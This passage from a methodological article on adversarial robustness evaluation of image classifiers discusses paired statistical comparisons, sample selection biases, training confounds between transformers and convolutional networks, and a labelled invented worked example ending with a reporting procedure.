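The formula also assumes the images are drawn at random. ImageNet's validation images are usually stored in one folder per class, so the first 1,000 in folder order cover only 20 classes, all of them fish or birds.

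### Two models on the same images

Testing both models on the same images removes much of the effect of chance on the comparison, because an unusually hard set of images lowers both scores. In Wang's test with a shortened AutoAttack, three of the four ImageNet models each scored 1.4 points below their leaderboard scores, so the gaps between those three hardly changed.

To see how much this helps, suppose two models face the same 1,000 images:

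| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A survives** | 445 images | 70 images |
| **A fails** | 40 images | 445 images |

Model A has 51.5% robust accuracy and model B has 48.5%. The gap of 3 points depends only on the 110 images where the models differ. Write b for the 70 images on which only A survives and c for the 40 on which only B does. The margin of the gap is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.96 × √109.1 / 1,000, or about 2.0 points.

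If each model had faced its own random 1,000 images, the margin would be

1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n), or about 4.4 points.

The 3-point gap that is clear in the paired test could therefore easily be chance in the unpaired one. Matching the paired test's margin of error with separate samples would take more than 4,000 images per model. Pairing helps more when the two models often fail on the same images, so the benefit is usually large for similar networks and smaller for very different ones.

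Papers often print a separate margin for each model and treat overlapping ranges as a tie, which is too cautious for paired results. In the example, the ranges overlap (48.4% to 54.6% for A and 45.4% to 51.6% for B), even though the gap between the models is larger than its own margin.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses the same two counts. Its statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which is 8.2 in the example. Two equally robust models would produce a value that large in only about 0.4% of samples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the test to language models that are all given the same prompts.

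The usual significance threshold of 5% is too lenient for a study with many comparisons, because some will pass by chance. The guardrail study compares ten models, or 45 pairs, so it divides 5% by 45 to get a threshold of 0.11%. The gap between A and B would be convincing if it were a paper's only comparison, but it would fail the 0.11% threshold.

A paired comparison requires both models' results on every image. A reader who knows only that A scored 51.5% and B 48.5% can't work out b and c, the numbers of images that only one of the two models classified correctly. Publishing a list of the images each model classified correctly under attack takes almost no effort and lets later researchers compare their own models on the same images.

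### Attack seeds and training runs

Attacks with random starting points can give different scores on the same images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of each model's scores was at most 0.018 points, less than two images in 10,000. All four runs used the same images, so this figure doesn't include sampling error. Reporting it as the uncertainty of a score makes the score look far more precise than it is.

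Software versions matter more here than the seed. When Croce and colleagues used different versions of two common libraries, a model's clean accuracy on the 5,000 ImageNet images changed by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images. They suspect the cause is small differences in how the libraries resize images.

Repeating an attack on the same images doesn't increase the sample size. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, runs each attack with three seeds on 713 images. Treating these runs as 2,139 separate trials would shrink the margin of error at 50% from 3.7 points to 2.1. The study instead records one result per image, decided by a majority of the three runs, and reports the variation between seeds separately. A majority vote suits its purpose of measuring how well an attack typically works, but for robust accuracy, an image should count as a failure if any run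 succeeds.

Training is random too. Two networks trained by the same recipe start from different weights and see the images in a different order, so they usually end up with slightly different robust accuracies. More test images or attack seeds can't reduce this variation. If its standard deviation is 0.5 points for each of two recipes, the gap between one network from each has a margin of 1.4 points from training alone. Someone choosing between two finished networks can ignore this, but a researcher who claims that one recipe is better needs several networks from each.

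### Leaving out misclassified images

Many studies attack only images that the model labels correctly. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, repeat the usual argument that an attack on a misclassified image succeeds by default and so provides no information about the attack or the defence. Under this rule, the denominator of the attack success rate is the number of correctly classified images rather than the number of all images, and the set of attacked images can differ between models.

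If each model is tested only on the images it classifies correctly, the test leaves out more of the hard images for a model with low clean accuracy. Two CIFAR-10 networks in the documentation by Croce and colleagues show this effect. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, all images | Share of correctly classified images that survive |
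|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12 | 91.73% | 57.58% | 62.8% |
| WideResNet-34-10, trained by low-temperature distillation | 85.21% | 56.94% | 66.8% |

XCiT-L12 classifies more images correctly under attack than the WideResNet, but scores four points lower in the last column. The WideResNet's evaluation left out 1,479 of the 10,000 images, while XCiT-L12's left out only 827.

Keeping only the images that every model labels correctly can favour the weaker model, even though all the models then face the same images. If model A labels 90 of 100 images correctly and model B labels 70 correctly, all of them among A's 90, the comparison keeps those 70 and leaves out the 20 that only A labels correctly.

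| Images | Number | A survives | B survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is correct without an attack | 70 | 48 | 50 |
| B is wrong without an attack | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 50 |

A's robust accuracy is 10 points higher than B's across all images, but B leads by 71% to 69% on the 70 images that both classify correctly before the attack. The ranking changes because limiting the comparison to those 70 removes 12 images on which A withstands every permitted change and B is wrong even without an attack.

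The filter also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the study. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks on 1,000 random validation images. The networks' clean accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%, and all 18 classified only 327 of the images correctly. A single inaccurate network can therefore exclude more than half of the images from every other network's score.

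The choice of images made little difference to that study's conclusion. In their main experiment, Su and colleagues excluded each network's own mistakes and found that the more accurate networks on the best trade-off curve could be fooled with smaller changes. They found the same trend on the 327 shared images, although the line fitted to the ℓ2 results was about a fifth flatter. However, the networks were undefended and differed greatly in clean accuracy, and a trend across such a wide range is easier to reproduce than the order of two models with close scores.

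For a comparison on a custom dataset, the main score should cover all the images and be reported with clean accuracy. A score on only the images that every model classifies correctly can also be useful if the paper reports how many there are.

### Easy and fragile images

Choosing images by how well they resist attack has a much larger effect. Pestana and colleagues collected Flickr photographs for the ImageNet classes and kept the 434,337 that three networks all labelled correctly. All three networks still labelled 15,554 of these correctly under PGD at ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

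An undefended ResNet-50 had 0.0% accuracy under this attack on 5,000 random ImageNet images and 99.8% on 5,000 of the selected photographs. The 99.8% score is circular, because ResNet-50 was one of the three networks used to select the photographs. But accuracy also rose from under 1% to 54% for VGG-16, which was not used in the selection. By contrast, three random sets of 5,000 ImageNet images gave nearly the same scores as one another.

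Pestana and colleagues say that some papers on defences have reported almost 100% accuracy by hand-picking clean images. A tester can accidentally do something similar by removing blurred, crowded or ambiguous pictures from a custom dataset, because the remaining images are probably harder to attack.

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same problem with transferred attacks. They used the 19,025 ImageNet images and seven networks from their study of wrong labels, with three attacks limited to 38/255. They drew 1,000 images at random, measured how often the attacks transferred, and repeated this 10,000 times. For a given attack and pair of networks, the highest and lowest success rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points.

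The figure compares the two most extreme results out of 10,000. With a success rate near 50%, sampling error alone would put them about 12 points apart. Two typical draws would differ by far less, and the average over all the draws closely matched the result on the full set. But sampling error doesn't fully explain the results for one attack with an average success rate of 12.5%. The supplement gives a range from 6.1% to 18.2%, or about 12 points, where random draws should span only about 8.

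The study found that ordinary noise or a change of contrast, within the same limit of 38/255, changed the label of 9,615 images on at least one of seven networks. These fragile images make up about half of the set, but the limit is very large and a failure on one network is enough for an image to count. Attacks made from fragile images transferred much more often than attacks made from the rest.

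A network's confidence helps identify such images. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest class probability by the highest and sorted the images by this ratio. On average, 34.2% of the PGD examples they made on the transformer ViT-L fooled AlexNet. The rate was 88.2% for the tenth of the images with the highest ratios and 1.7% for the tenth with the lowest.

They suggest removing images from both ends of this order, which reduced the largest spread from 12.5 to 7.6 points. But the score then no longer describes the full range of images. Drawing a fixed share of the test set from each level of confidence would make the score more stable without excluding any kind of image. These results are for transferred attacks, so the percentages don't apply to robust accuracy under a white-box attack.

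### A check with 512 images

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured robust accuracy on 512 random images because their version of diffusion-based purification made classifying one CIFAR-10 image about 190 times slower. To test whether such a small sample can stand in for a full test set, they also ran AutoAttack on published models and compared the results with RobustBench's.

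Of the 25 scores listed for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 16 were within 1.5 points of the leaderboard, and the largest difference was 3.0 points. All 25 differences are smaller than the sampling margin for 512 images. This is good evidence that the sample was roughly representative for these models and that the attack software worked properly on them.

Several pairs of models with close scores changed places on the sample of 512 images, although Nie and colleagues write that the relative performance of the methods stayed the same. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that 512 images are enough to rank close models. In the ℓ2 norm, for example, two WideResNet-28-10 models have robust accuracies of 66.44% and 66.09% on the leaderboard, but had 66.41% and 67.77% on the sample.

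The 25 results aren't independent tests of the sample either, because models for the same dataset were tested on the same images. Of the 11 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, ten scored higher on the sample than on the leaderboard, and the average difference over all 11 was 1.2 points. The sample was probably a little easy for them.

Nie and colleagues handled this correctly by testing the older models on the same 512 images. With a WideResNet-28-10, their defence had 70.64% robust accuracy, 5.4 points more than the 65.24% of the best older model trained without extra data. The lead would have looked like 7.2 points if they had used that model's leaderboard score of 63.44%.

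The paper reports 70.64% ± 0.39. The ±0.39 probably reflects variation between repeated runs of the randomised defence. It is too small to be the sampling margin, which is about 3.9 percentage points for 512 images.

Agreement on the older models also couldn't show that the attack worked on the new defence. Kassis and colleagues later found that tests of diffusion purification had used faulty attacks, and attacking all 10,000 images would not have corrected that error.

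If computing time is limited, a strong attack on fewer images is usually better than a weak attack on many. Running 200 attack steps on each of 500 images takes as many steps in total as running 10 on each of 10,000. The smaller sample has a margin of error of about four points, which the tester can calculate and report. The short attack can be wrong by an unknown amount, which was more than 50 points for the encoder ViT-B/16 in the study by Huang and colleagues.

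## Differences in training that are mistaken for differences between models

Even if a tester evaluates two models on the same images and label set with the same strong attack, a gap in robust accuracy may come from their architecture (the design of the network), their training or both. The purpose of the comparison determines what the tester has to hold constant.

| Question | What has to match | What may differ |
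|---|---|---|
| Which finished model is more robust? | the test: images, label set, norm, ε and attack strength | everything about the models' design and training |
| Which architecture is more robust? | the test, the training data, any pretraining, the model size, the norm and ε in training, and either the training recipe or the effort spent tuning it | the architecture |
| Which training method gives more robustness? | the test, the architecture, its size, and every part of training that isn't under study | the method |

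A leaderboard answers only the question about finished models.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

A dispute over whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks shows how easily differences in training are mistaken for differences between models. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected to two papers that had found transformers more robust. Those papers compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, with much larger transformers such as ViT-B, which has about 86 million, and the models were also trained differently.

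Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. After 100 epochs (passes through the training images) of ordinary training on ImageNet, the two had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, about a quarter of one 8-bit step, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. Both scored zero at 4/255, so the researchers then trained them adversarially at that limit, using a single attack step per image to save time.

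Researchers tried to train ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with the same recipe, but neither network's usual recipe suited the other. ResNet-50 is usually trained with a simple optimiser, SGD (the optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), and light data augmentation, or random alteration of the training images. With that recipe, DeiT-S had 31.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 8.4 points less than with its own. DeiT-S is usually trained with the optimiser AdamW and heavy augmentation, which includes blending pairs of images. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with heavy augmentation. Even DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD with its usual recipe. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised that to about 44%.

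So the final comparison used each network's own optimiser and augmentation. The only part of the transformer's setup that helped ResNet-50 was the activation function, GELU, a smooth version of ReLU.

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

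Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks if the convolutional networks properly adopt the transformers' training recipes. They treat the activation function as part of the recipe, but it is also part of the network, so it could equally count as architecture. The 9-point robustness advantage of DeiT-S over a standard ResNet-50 would then be a difference between architectures, caused by the activation function rather than attention.

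The two networks also tie only under the norm they were trained against. Singh and colleagues tested them again on RobustBench's ImageNet images. Under ℓ∞ at 4/255, ResNet-50 had 35.5% robust accuracy and the transformer had 36.6%. Under ℓ2 at 2.0, ResNet-50 had 18.2% and the transformer had 41.4%.

In the same year, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Robust ART*. They trained 49 architectures on ImageNet under what they call aligned settings, with 100 epochs, the same learning-rate schedule and the same light augmentation for all. But they used SGD for the convolutional networks and AdamW for the transformers, because transformers fail to train with SGD. The five most robust architectures under AutoAttack were all transformers.

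This ranking covers networks with ordinary training. For such networks, Bai and colleagues had also found that the transformer had a small lead at a tiny ε, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The transformer's lead in *Robust ART* also depends on perturbation size. Under ℓ∞ PGD, the transformer DeiT beat the convolutional ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255.

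The light augmentation also lowered the transformers' clean accuracy. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% under the aligned settings and 75.1% with a recipe designed for it. Yet its robustness score at the smallest perturbation sizes was higher under the aligned settings, at 22.3% against 18.7%. The likely reason is that the score covers only images the model classified correctly before the attack. Tang and colleagues report one minus the attack success rate, and for one network this exceeds clean accuracy, which robust accuracy can't do. If so, multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives 14.8% and 14.0%, which are nearly equal.

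Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, also attribute earlier contradictions to different perturbation sizes. They adversarially trained newer networks at 4/255 and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. The transformer Swin beat the convolutional ConvNeXt at each of three matched model sizes, by 1.3, 0.5 and 2.2 points. With 1,000 images, leads this small could be due to chance. Swin-B led ViT-B, another transformer of about the same size, by 7.6 points, more than three times Swin's largest lead over ConvNeXt.

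### The same recipe for both, or the best recipe for each

"The same recipe" isn't a neutral choice, since somebody has to choose which one. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, adversarially trained four architectures with two recipes. The first is the usual one for transformers, with heavy augmentation. The second has three changes:

- It uses only light augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping.
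- It increases ε gradually over the first ten epochs.
- It has ten times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. The networks have between 22 and 29 million weights.

| Architecture | Usual recipe | Light recipe | Rank, usual | Rank, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 (transformer layout without attention) | 34.08% | 34.72% | 1 | 4 |
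| DeiT-S (transformer) | 32.70% | 37.90% | 2 | 3 |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer) | 28.70% | 41.78% | 3 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 0.08%, training collapsed | 44.44% | 4 | 1 |

The order reverses completely. Either column could appear in a paper as a fair comparison of architectures with one shared recipe. (PoolFormer kept the usual weight decay in both columns because its training collapsed with the larger one.)

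Reducing the augmentation accounted for 9.4 points of XCiT-S12's 13.1-point gain. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is already so demanding that heavily altered images use up capacity without helping. In ordinary training, the heavy augmentation recipe was better for all four architectures, so a recipe that suits a network in one kind of training can be a poor choice in the other. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, gained the most, so the benefit isn't specific to transformers.

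Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation can work after all if adversarial training starts from a network that has already had ordinary training. They added improvements to the recipe one at a time. These are their results for two small networks, both with a convolutional stem, under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.6% | 34.4% | ConvNeXt-T by 3.2 |
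| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 42.2% | 44.3% | ViT-S by 2.1 |
| Add heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% | ConvNeXt-T by 3.5 |
| Train for 300 epochs | 49.5% | 48.1% | ConvNeXt-T by 1.4 |

Better training added 12 points to one network and 14 to the other, while the gap between them never exceeded 3.5 points. A researcher who stopped after the second row would have recommended the transformer, but the leader changed twice across the table, even though both networks were trained with the same recipe as each other in every row.

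Training both architectures with the same recipe is still a sensible control, because it shows what happens when someone replaces the architecture in an existing training pipeline and changes nothing else. The result applies to that recipe, and it may reflect only that the recipe was designed with one of the architectures in mind. Repeating the comparison with a second recipe shows whether the ranking depends on the recipe.

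Training each architecture with its own best recipe measures how robust each one can become when trained well, and avoids penalising a network for a badly chosen optimiser. But nobody knows the best recipe for any architecture, so researchers have to use the best one found so far, which favours the architecture that has received more tuning. They can limit this advantage by giving each architecture the same number of trial runs or the same computing time, and reporting which they chose.

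*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the largest recent study with separate tuning. It adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets, such as aircraft, flowers and satellite images, using two adversarial training losses, and tuned the settings separately for every combination of network, dataset and loss. When all the weights were trained for 50 epochs, a convolutional architecture came first on every dataset, and the best network overall was a ConvNeXt with 80 to 90 million weights.

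The ranking combines clean accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack in three norms and under common corruptions such as blur, so it doesn't show which architecture would rank first under ℓ∞ alone. The study covers only small training sets and networks of up to 90 million weights. Each network had a fixed amount of computing time for tuning, so slower networks had fewer tuning trials.

TRADES is a training loss that combines cross-entropy on clean images with a penalty for any change in the predicted probabilities under attack. Convolutional networks and hybrids (networks with both convolution and attention) did better with TRADES than with the usual cross-entropy on attacked images, while transformers did about equally well with either. A comparison that used only TRADES would therefore favour convolutional networks more than one that used only cross-entropy on attacked images.

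The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) largely agrees with Bai and colleagues. It says that early claims for transformers often rested on unfair comparisons, and that convolutional networks can match or beat transformers under controlled conditions. It also describes collapse during adversarial training as less common in convolutional networks. That may be true when they are trained with their standard recipes, but ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, and ConvNeXt-T collapsed with heavy augmentation. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that the comparisons mostly measure performance and don't analyse what attention does during adversarial training.

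The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the two families. Which one leads depends on the recipe, the norm and the particular designs, and on the dataset, as the results on the ImageNet subsets showed. A claim such as "this ConvNeXt beats this ViT under this recipe at 4/255" is much easier to defend.

### Extra training data

Extra training images can raise robust accuracy more than many architecture changes do. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) trained the same WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 with different numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model. The classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 56.18% with 50,000 synthetic images, 58.62% with 200,000 and 59.74% with a million. The standard deviation over three training runs was at most 0.26 points, so the 3.6-point gain isn't due to chance.

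*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with synthetic images was more robust than a WideResNet-34-20 trained without them, although the WideResNet has 16 times as many weights. A reader who didn't know that the training data differed could easily conclude that the smaller architecture is better.

The quality of the images matters as well as their number. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.58 points above the previous best. Real images help less if they are unlike the test images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) added unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10, choosing those an ordinary classifier was most confident about. Increasing their number from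 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but a million gave no further gain, probably because the extra images fitted CIFAR-10's classes less well.

A model labelled "no extra data" may still have been trained on additional synthetic images. Wang and colleagues used no external dataset, but they trained their networks on far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. To compare architectures, researchers need to train them on the same images, including the same synthetic ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) varies model size, dataset size and synthetic image quality separately to estimate the effect of each. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises evidence that better synthetic data makes adversarial training more efficient, while poor data limits the benefit of a larger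 dataset.

### Pretraining and model size

Pretraining can raise robust accuracy, leave it almost unchanged or lower it. In the first two rows of Singh and colleagues' results above, starting from an ordinarily trained network added 4.6 points for ConvNeXt-T and 9.9 for ViT-S. Liu and colleagues found that starting Swin-B from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger set of labelled images, barely changed its accuracy (57.4% against 57.3%), though training progressed faster. Part of the benefit of pretraining may therefore be a head start, which matters more in a short training run. Starting ViT-B from CLIP's caption-trained weights lowered its robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

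CLIP weights aren't always a bad starting point, however. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a ConvNeXt pretrained with CLIP ranked fourth among 80 combinations of network and loss. The same study tested networks that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. These took the top three places when the researchers fine-tuned for only five epochs or fine-tuned only the last layer, but the best of them came ninth when the whole network was fine-tuned for 50 epochs.

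Researchers working on custom datasets usually start from downloaded weights, so two networks trained identically on the new dataset can still differ in robustness because they were pretrained differently. Debenedetti and colleagues found that networks pretrained with their light recipe were up to 5.5 points more robust on four smaller datasets than those pretrained with the usual recipe.

Larger networks are usually more robust. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ViT-B, with 83 million weights, beat ViT-S, with 21 million, by 6 points. A large transformer could therefore lead a small convolutional network by several points because of its size alone. But a larger network may also need different training. Debenedetti and colleagues' largest XCiT had 43.78% robust accuracy when each training attack had one step, below the medium-sized model's 45.24%. With two steps, the largest model reached 47.60%.

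### The norm and perturbation size in training

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to the attacks it is trained on, so a test in the same norm and at the same ε favours it. Two ResNet-50 networks with GELU, trained in nearly the same way, show the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues tested the one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and measured 18.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 2.0. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the other against ℓ2 perturbations, and it had 35.6% robust accuracy at the larger ℓ2 size of 3.0.

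When two models are trained at different ε, their ranking can reverse as the attack ε changes. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-152, one trained at 4/255 and the other at 16/255. Against attacks at 4/255, the first had 46.7% robust accuracy and the second 41.0%, but at 8/255 the second was ahead. The second also has a component meant to remove noise from its features, so the difference in training ε may not be the only cause.

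Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem at 4/255, and it had 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. After 25 more epochs at 8/255, the same network had 33.2%, while its clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.7%. Someone choosing between finished models can treat such differences as part of the models, but someone comparing architectures should train both networks with the norm and ε used in the test.

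### What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

Comparing a robust network with an ordinary one is meant to compare training methods, so both networks need the same architecture. Papers on robust models seldom report the clean accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. In VanillaBench, Bunzel looked for this figure for all 186 robust models on RobustBench and subtracted it from each model's clean accuracy.

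| Ranking | Models with a match | Mean gap in points | Exact matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 96 | −7.59 | 41 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −3.50 | 9 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −17.47 | 10 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −8.52 | 30 | −8.52 |

Without matching, the cost looks much larger. Compared with the best ordinary model of any architecture, the mean gap ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points, but part of that comes from better architectures and more training data. (Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption puts the highest clean accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 64%, although their mean in the tables is 87.49%.)

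Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximations. Where Bunzel found no published figure for an architecture, he used one for a related architecture, such as WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The CIFAR-100 gap also seems to contain a mistake. The paper places the top model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its substitute. This implies 95.34% for the substitute, which is the paper's figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the 17.47-point gap is probably too large, and the 13.96 points from exact matches are the safer estimate.

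Models with the same architecture can still differ in how they were trained. Bunzel took the accuracies of the ordinary networks from public model collections and the original papers, while many of the robust models were trained with extra or synthetic images and newer recipes. For ImageNet, he deliberately used older weights even where the software library also offered weights from an improved recipe. More accurate ordinary networks would widen the gaps between ordinary and robust models.

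The measured drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training can depend on the baseline. Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-S12 has 72.34% clean accuracy after adversarial training with the light recipe. The same architecture reaches 78.96% after ordinary training with light augmentation and the larger weight decay, and 80.53% with the usual heavy recipe. The drop is therefore 6.6 points if the recipes match and 8.2 if each kind of training uses the recipe that suits it better.

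## A worked comparison on a custom dataset

An invented example shows how these influences add up when someone compares a score on a custom dataset with a published one. A team picks ten ImageNet classes and adversarially trains a ResNet-50 on their roughly 13,000 training images. The team attacks the network on the 500 validation images of those classes with 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 4/255, and measures 75% robust accuracy. A model on the ImageNet leaderboard has 60% at the same perturbation size. The team concludes that its network is 15 points more robust.

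The two tests used the same norm and perturbation size but different label sets, images and attacks. The team's network has no output for the other 990 ImageNet classes, so they can't test it on all of ImageNet, but they can test the leaderboard model on the ten classes. That makes it a reference model, a public model with a known benchmark score that a tester evaluates again on the custom dataset to link the custom results to the benchmark.

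### Taking the gap apart

The team downloads the leaderboard model and changes one part of the test at a time. These figures are invented too.

| Test of the leaderboard model | Images | Possible answers | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | RobustBench's 5,000 | 1,000 | AutoAttack | 60% |
| Only the ten classes' images | the team's 500 | 1,000 | AutoAttack | 68% |
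| With logit masking | the team's 500 | 10 | AutoAttack | 86% |
| With the team's attack | the team's 500 | 10 | PGD, 20 steps | 88% |

They also run AutoAttack on their own network, and its robust accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

The rise from 60% to 68% comes from the images, because the ten classes are easier for this model than the average ImageNet class. With 500 images, the 8-point rise is uncertain by about four points either way. Other classes could have lowered the score. Croce and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 models differed greatly between classes, and that the differences depended on the norm. Accuracy on deer images fell unusually far under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks.

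The rise from 68% to 86% comes from the change in label set. Masking the 990 classes outside the dataset can't lower true robust accuracy. Here it adds 90 images to the robust count because the attack could push them into one of those classes but not into any of the nine other classes in the dataset. The last two percentage points come from the weaker attack, which misses adversarial examples for ten images.

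The next table compares the two models after each correction.

| Comparison | Team's network | Leaderboard model | Team's lead | Difference just removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 75% | 60% | +15 | none |
| Same images | 75% | 68% | +7 | easier classes |
| Same images and label set | 75% | 86% | −11 | fewer wrong answers |
| Both under 20-step PGD | 75% | 88% | −13 | different attacks |
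| Both under AutoAttack | 70% | 86% | −16 | PGD's unequal shortfall |

The team's network appeared to be 15 points more robust than the leaderboard model but was actually 16 points less robust. Testing both models with the same weak attack, PGD, still biased the comparison by three points in favor of the team's network, because PGD overestimated its robustness by five points and the leaderboard model's by two. The order in which the team makes the corrections affects the size of each one but not the final difference.

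Suppose that, under attack, 110 of the 500 images are classified correctly only by the leaderboard model and 30 only by the team's network. The team's network is then 16 points less accurate under attack, with a paired margin of error of about 4.4 points, so chance can't explain the deficit.

The leaderboard model is therefore more robust on this ten-class task. However, it learned from about 100 times as many images and may have a better architecture, so the result doesn't show that the team's training method is worse. To test the method, the team would have to train the same architecture on the same images with another method.

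### Why one reference model isn't enough

A single reference model shows only how much its own score changes with the dataset. Other models' scores may change by different amounts. From ImageNet to ImageNet-100, for example, the adversarially trained networks gained between 4 and 13 points. With three or four reference models, the team can check whether their ranking and the gaps between them stay similar on the ten classes.

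Models for the comparison can be chosen fairly easily from RobustBench. According to Bunzel, it lists 30 robust ImageNet models and records each one's architecture and whether it was trained on additional data. A sensible selection would include a model with the team's own architecture, one near the top of the leaderboard and one near the bottom. Adding an ordinary ImageNet network would help check the attack, because such a network should have almost no robust accuracy at 4/255, and a high score would mean something is wrong with the attack.

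All the published models in the comparison need to go through the same test. When Nie and colleagues tested their purification defence on 512 ImageNet images, they re-ran four older models, which all scored 0.7 to 2.9 points higher than on the leaderboard. But they copied the scores of two models by Bai and colleagues from the original paper. In their table, an older ResNet-50 therefore leads Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 37.89% to 35.51%, although the older model's leaderboard score, 34.96%, is lower than both.

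The mixture also affects their conclusion that the defence gains more on the transformer DeiT-S than on WideResNet-50-2. They report gains over the older model of 7.68 points on DeiT-S and 5.14 points on WideResNet-50-2, but they copied the DeiT-S baseline from published results and re-ran the WideResNet baseline. With published baselines for both, the gains would be 7.68 and 6.25 points, which would reduce the transformer's extra gain by about 44%.

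### A procedure for reporting

The case suggests an order of work:

1. Choose the classes and images before running any attack, and publish both lists. ImageNet's class codes are safer than names, since two of its classes are called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine. Wu and colleagues found such different scores on their six ten-class subsets that "ten ImageNet classes" tells a reader very little.
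2. Reproduce a published score. Before using a reference model on the custom dataset, run it on the benchmark's own images. RobustBench publishes the identifiers of its 5,000 ImageNet images for this. If AutoAttack takes too long, compare at least the clean accuracy, which already reveals wrong preprocessing or a shuffled class list.
3. Fix the units and preprocessing. Make resizing and standardisation part of each model, let the attack change pixel values between 0 and 1, and give ε on that scale. If models use different resolutions, say so. Croce and colleagues allow this and treat resolution as a design choice, like architecture.
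4. Apply masking inside the model. Pass only the ten chosen logits to the attack and renumber the labels from 0 to 9. If clean accuracy then drops to about 10%, the labels and logits are probably in different orders.
5. Run one attack suite on every model, using the same implementation. Cinà and colleagues found that the library alone can ruin an attack. Add an adaptive attack for any model with an unusual component.
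6. Repeat the test at several perturbation sizes and draw the robustness curves.
7. Save the result for every image, and give paired intervals for the differences between models.
8. State each model's training images, pretraining, and the norm and ε used in adversarial training.
9. Release the code and the exact weights tested.

An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because results such as "A is more robust against one attack and B against another" don't settle which model is more robust. Suppose the model correctly classifies 72% of the images under one attack and 74% under another. If the attacks succeed on partly different images, the figure to report is the share classified correctly under both, which might be 70%.

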